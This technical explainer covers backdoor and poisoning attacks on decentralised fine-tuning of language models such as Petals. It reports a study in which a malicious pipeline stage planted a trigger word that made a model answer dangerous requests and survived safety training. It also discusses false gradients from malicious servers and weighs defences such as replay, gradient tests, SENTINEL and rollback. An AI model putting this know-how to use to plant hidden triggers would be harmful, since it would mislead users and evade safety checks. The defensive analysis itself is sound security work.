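The finished model answered 94% of dangerous requests that included the trigger word. After the same training without the attack, it answered 20%. The loss on the finance task was nearly the same in both cases, so the other participants would have had no reason to suspect anything. After Ersoy and colleagues gave the model another 500 steps of safety training, the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of the dangerous requests. When the attacker had instead added the whole change at the start, the safety training removed the backdoor.

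The result is striking because the attacker controlled only a quarter of the layers, but it comes from one small model, one dataset and one trigger word. Another model, Llama Guard, classified the replies as safe or unsafe.

Ersoy and colleagues write that the attack threatens existing systems with similar decentralised fine-tuning, and cite the 2023 Petals paper as their example. Their claim is right about some parts of the attack but not others.

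| What the attack relies on | In the experiment | In Petals |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker can download the base model | Yes | Yes |
| The attacker knows which layers it holds | Yes | Yes, the operator can even choose them |
| The attacker can change the weights it runs | Yes | Yes |
| Those weights become part of the finished model | Yes | No, the user keeps only the adapter |

The last row shows why the attack, as Ersoy and colleagues designed it, doesn't produce a permanently compromised model in Petals. In the experiment, the user collects all four stages at the end, including the altered one, but a Petals client never collects a server's weights. Its finance adapter would contain whatever the client learned from the gradients, while the backdoor would remain on the attacker's machine. Once the client used the adapter with honest servers, the trigger word should do nothing unusual.

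The altered weights would still be dangerous while clients use the server. An operator could prepare the same change for their own blocks, load it and join the swarm. Any client whose chain included that server might then get harmful replies to requests that contain the trigger. This would be easier than the original attack because the operator wouldn't need a training run to hide the change in, could add all of it at once, and wouldn't have to worry about later safety training. The server would be sending false activations during inference, and the attack would end when the client stopped using that server.

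To make a backdoor last in Petals, an operator would have to get it into the client's adapter through false gradients or false activations. Ersoy and colleagues didn't test this and list LoRA and other parameter-efficient methods as future work. They also left out attackers at the first and last stages, who would have other options. In a public Petals swarm, strangers may run those stages too, including the first, which returns the soft prompt's gradient directly to the client.

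## Checking a fine-tuning run and the adapter it produces

Petals' client code checks that activations arrive in an array of the right shape, but the function that runs the backward pass doesn't check the gradients that servers return. If a false gradient arrives on time, the client records the request as a success. A user who wants more protection has to add it. An obvious place to look for a method is federated learning, in which many people train one model together and some may be dishonest.

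### Why robust averaging doesn't carry over

In federated learning, each participant has a copy of the whole model and uses their own examples to compute a gradient for all the trained parameters. The system averages these gradients and uses the result to update the parameters. One participant can move a plain average anywhere by sending a large enough gradient, so researchers have designed robust averages that limit the influence of outliers.

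Two of the Petals developers helped to build such a system. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, used a method called CenteredClip. For gradients $g_1,\dots,g_n$, it finds the vector $x$ for which

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(g_i-x)\,\min\left\{1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert g_i-x\rVert}\right\}=0.$$

CenteredClip counts a gradient in full if it is within a distance $\tau$ of the estimate $x$, and gives one further away only the influence it would have at distance $\tau$. Suppose four participants send −2 and a fifth sends +18. The plain average is +2, which has the wrong sign. With $\tau=1$, CenteredClip gives −1.75.

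Clipping limits the damage in one step, but an attacker could still send slightly false gradients for thousands of steps. Participants therefore publish hashes of their gradients, then jointly draw at random who will recompute whose. They can recompute each other's gradients because everyone has the training data and knows which examples each participant used. The others ban anyone who makes a false accusation. Gorbunov and colleagues report that the method protected training against seven kinds of attack on an image classifier and four on a small language model.

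In Petals, one client owns the trained parameters, and all its gradients pass through the servers that may be malicious. Servers at different stages compute successive steps of the same gradient calculation, so their results can't be averaged. Dolatabadi and colleagues make the same point about other systems that split a model into stages.

The nearest equivalent is to take a robust average of the soft-prompt gradients from separate parts of a batch, which may travel through different chains. This helps only if most parts pass through honest servers alone. With chains of fourteen servers, about half of the parts would pass through a malicious one even if only 5% of servers were malicious. If a malicious server alone holds some block, it can falsify the gradients of every part in the same way, and the robust average will then be false too. Clipping can also weaken a correct gradient that differs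 from the others because its part of the batch contains unusual examples.

Combining clipping with random recomputation still helps a single client. In the earlier example, with Adam in place of clipping, an operator needed about 50 steps to plant a chosen soft prompt. A client that replays 5% of its steps has a 5% chance of catching a server that cheats once and a 92% chance of catching one that cheats in 50 steps.

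### Replaying a backward pass

Because Petals servers never change their weights, a correct gradient for a given request is still correct a week later, apart from rounding. In the client code, a backward request contains the stage's recorded input, the gradient of its output and any trained vectors for its blocks, which is everything another server needs to repeat the work. To check server $i$:

1. The client sends $h_{i-1}$ and $g_i$ to a second server with the same blocks.
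2. The second server runs the blocks forward and then backward, and returns its own $g_{i-1}$.
3. The client compares this with the gradient from server $i$.

The released client discards its records of each stage as the backward pass moves through the chain, so an auditing client would have to keep copies of them until it has decided what to check. Replaying the backward pass through one BLOOM stage requires uploading about 58 MB for seven of the 32 reviews in the earlier example, the most that fit in one part. At 25 Mbit/s, the upload takes 18 seconds.

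The client needs a tolerance for gradients as well as activations. One of the developers' software tests, *test chained calls*, sets an absolute tolerance of 0.0001 for both the forward and backward passes. That would be a poor rule for catching a malicious server because gradients are, according to Dolatabadi and colleagues, orders of magnitude smaller than activations. If the correct number is 0.00001 and a server returns −0.00001, the two differ by only 0.00002, so the client would accept the reversed gradient. A client should measure the difference relative to the length of the gradient.

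A backward replay can also confirm a gradient that is wrong for training. In the earlier example with $p=0.5$, server B receives $h=1$ and should return $3h=3$. Suppose it returns 1 but computes the backward pass honestly. The client calculates an output gradient of $1-6=-5$, and B correctly turns this into −15. A second server replaying the backward pass also gets −15, although the right activation would have led to −9. The client therefore has to replay the forward pass as well. This adds relatively little time, since at the speeds Borzunov and colleagues measured in 2023, the forward pass for 32 reviews takes about 15 seconds and the backward pass about 49.

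The client can also send one randomly chosen part of each batch through two chains with no servers in common and compare the resulting soft-prompt gradients. With five parts per batch, this adds about 20% to the computation. A server that falsifies one part in every step has a one-in-five chance of being caught at each step, and about a 99% chance of being caught within 20 steps. After a mismatch, the client has to replay the individual stages to find the server at fault.

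### Testing a gradient with forward passes

A standard way to check a gradient without computing it again is to change the input slightly and see whether the output changes as the gradient predicts. Petals has no such feature, but a client could do something similar.

Suppose a server computes $y=f(x)$. The client sends it the output gradient $g_y$, and the server returns the input gradient $g_x$. Choose a direction $v$ and a small number $\epsilon$. If $g_x$ is correct, then

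$$g_x\cdot v\;\approx\;g_y\cdot\frac{f(x+\epsilon v)-f(x)}{\epsilon}.$$

Both sides estimate how fast the loss changes as the input moves along $v$. In the earlier example, B computes $f(h)=3h$, receives an output gradient of −3 and falsely returns +9. With $v=1$, the right-hand side is

$$-3\times\frac{3(h+\epsilon)-3h}{\epsilon}=-9.$$

The left-hand side is +9, so the test exposes the false gradient.

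The client has to get the forward passes from a source other than B. If it asked B for $f(h+\epsilon)$, B could return $3h-3\epsilon$ instead of $3h+3\epsilon$. The right-hand side would then be +9, and the false gradient would pass the check.

With real activations, $v$ is a long vector, and the test misses any error at right angles to it. As with random projections of activations, the client should therefore choose $v$ at random, and only after the server has returned its gradient. If the entries of $v$ are drawn from a standard normal distribution, the error's dot product with $v$ is, in absolute value, less than a tenth of the error's length about 8% of the time. With three independent directions, all three results would be that small only about once in 2,000 tries. Gorbunov and colleagues similarly use a random direction to check that participants have carried out the clipping correctly,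 and they also reveal it only after the participants have committed to their results.

Rounding makes the choice of $\epsilon$ difficult. Take $f(h)=h^2$ at $h=1$, where the true slope is 2, and suppose the server rounds its outputs to two decimal places.

| $\epsilon$ | Slope from exact outputs | Slope from rounded outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 2.01 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 2.001 | 0 |

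A large step gives the wrong slope because the function curves. A very small step changes the output by less than the rounding error, so the measured slope falls to zero. If each output can be off by $r$, the slope estimated with a step of $\epsilon$ can be off by $2r/\epsilon$.

Rounding errors in Petals are significant. The developers' commit log gives an average error of about 2% for 8-bit computation, with a tenth of errors above 5%. Both forward passes should run on the same machine, so that the errors from its compressed weights mostly cancel. Errors from rounding that depends on the input, and from compressing the vectors that servers send, don't cancel. Before a client could use this test to accuse a server, someone would have to measure how much the results differ between honest machines.

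The dot-product test needs two forward passes, which take about 30 seconds at the 2023 speeds, compared with 49 seconds for a backward replay. Replay is the better choice when a second Petals server holds the same blocks, because it takes only modestly longer and checks every number in the gradient rather than one combination of them. The dot-product test makes more sense for a client that runs the suspected blocks on its own GPU and has too little memory for a backward pass.

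A client can also test the whole chain at once because it has the labels and computes the loss itself. With a simple optimiser and step size $\eta$, a step along the gradient $G$ should lower the loss on the same examples by roughly $\eta\lVert G\rVert^2$. In the worked example, $G=-18$ and $\eta=0.01$, so the loss should fall by about 3.2. It falls by 2.7, from 4.5 to 1.84. With the false gradient of +18, the predicted fall is also 3.2, but the loss rises by 3.8. Measuring the new loss takes an extra forward pass, which has to go through honest servers, and the client won't detect a server that falsifies the gradient for only a few of the examples.

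### Looking for unusual activations and gradients

Dolatabadi and colleagues designed SENTINEL to find malicious machines without repeating their work. Trusted verifier machines sit between the stages and keep a moving average of the activations and gradients that pass through. They flag a machine if its results are unusually far from that average on any of four measures. A very large deviation leads to an immediate ban. Smaller deviations count as violations, and five violations lead to a ban, though 100 clean steps remove one violation.

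In the 600-million-parameter model, SENTINEL caught every machine that sent zeros, random numbers or old vectors in place of activations or gradients. It also caught every machine that reversed the sign of its activations, after about six steps on average, but none that reversed the sign of their gradients. This is probably because honest gradients vary around an average close to zero, so a reversed gradient is no further from the average than a correct one.

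Reversed gradients did little harm in that experiment, but they can ruin a Petals user's adapter if a malicious server is the only one holding a block.

When three of the eight machines at each stage were malicious and used a mix of methods, SENTINEL found 87 to 92% of them, depending on the training text. Between 8 and 18% of the machines it flagged were honest. Repeating all the work on a second set of machines would in principle have caught every malicious machine, but would have halved the training speed.

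Several of SENTINEL's assumptions don't fit a Petals swarm.

| SENTINEL assumes | In Petals |
|---|---|
| A trusted machine sees everything that passes between stages | The client can do this itself |
| Most machines at every stage are honest | A block may have only one server |
| Training starts with a period in which all machines are honest (1,000 steps in the experiments) | Strangers take part from the first step, and the whole run may last only 1,000 steps |
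| Honest machines run the first and last layers | Strangers may run the first and last blocks |

A client could use simple statistics to reject zeros or enormous gradients with almost no computation, but it would need to replay the computation to catch a reversed gradient. SENTINEL isn't designed to detect backdoors, so a user has to look for them in the finished adapter.

### Testing the adapter on another chain

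Training programs usually test the result on labelled examples set aside from training. In Petals, the choice of servers for this test matters as much as the choice of examples. In the earlier case where B skipped its work throughout the run, new examples would also give a loss of 0 if they went through B, but 72 through an honest server.

The test chain should therefore contain none of the servers used in training. The client has to log their identities during the run and exclude them with the `blocked_servers` option, though this would not block a server that returns with a new identity. A malicious server in the test chain can also make a good adapter look bad. If the adapter does well on one chain and badly on another, the client should try a third chain or replay some of the stages before discarding it.

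For some tasks, the user can avoid volunteers' servers altogether by offloading, which is very slow for writing text but much faster when it processes many examples together. On a single RTX 3090, Borzunov and colleagues measured 109 tokens per second for large batches. At that speed, testing a soft prompt on 1,000 reviews of 128 tokens takes about 22 minutes. Few home computers have the roughly 176 GB of RAM that BLOOM needs at one byte per parameter, but a user could rent a computer that does for an hour.

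Even an honest test can miss behaviour that depends on rare inputs. If one review in 50 mentions a particular company and the adapter misclassifies all of those reviews, its accuracy on a test set falls by only about two percentage points. The user may not notice the drop, because they don't know how accurate an honestly trained adapter would have been. If the trigger appears in only one review in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that the test set doesn't contain it.

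More tests of the same kind may not help. The backdoored model that Ersoy and colleagues trained gave safe replies to 80% of dangerous requests when the trigger word was absent, about the same share as a model trained without the attack. A user could have tested both its financial knowledge and its safety and found nothing wrong.

Users can check the adapter more effectively if they can guess what an attacker would want. They can measure accuracy separately for each company, language or product instead of relying on one average. They can also change only the company's name in a review and see whether the prediction changes. These checks work for a plausible target, such as a competitor's name, but not for a trigger that the attacker chose arbitrarily.

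### Checkpoints and rollback

If a client finds a false gradient, it has to ban the server and also restore a copy of the adapter from before the error, because the error is already in the current one. These saved copies, or checkpoints, are small in Petals. A checkpoint with a soft prompt of 16 BLOOM vectors, a small classification head and Adam's running averages takes up about 3 MB, so a client can save one after each of 1,000 steps and use only 3 GB. The checkpoint needs to include Adam's averages so that the client can undo the slowdown that one huge false gradient causes.

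How far to go back depends on when the server first joined the chain. If a server joined at step 400 and a replay exposes it at step 600, any of its earlier gradients may also be false. The safest choice is to return to the checkpoint from before step 400, which loses about three and a half hours of training at the 2023 speeds. To do this, the client needs a log of the servers it used at each step.

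The client can sometimes save part of that work by checking old steps. To check step 450, it can load the checkpoint from before that step, send the same reviews through a trusted chain and compare the new soft-prompt gradient with the one it used at the time. If the two agree, step 450 was sound. The old soft-prompt gradient takes up less than 1 MB, and the client doesn't need to keep all the activations and gradients, which would take about 1 GB per step in a chain of three servers. The method works only if the client can reproduce any random choices its training program made, and it doesn't show which server caused a bad step.

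In systems where servers train their own stages, a client would need a copy of every stage's weights from the time of an old step to repeat it this way. But if the malicious server took part from the first step, a Petals user may have to restart the whole run from the original model.
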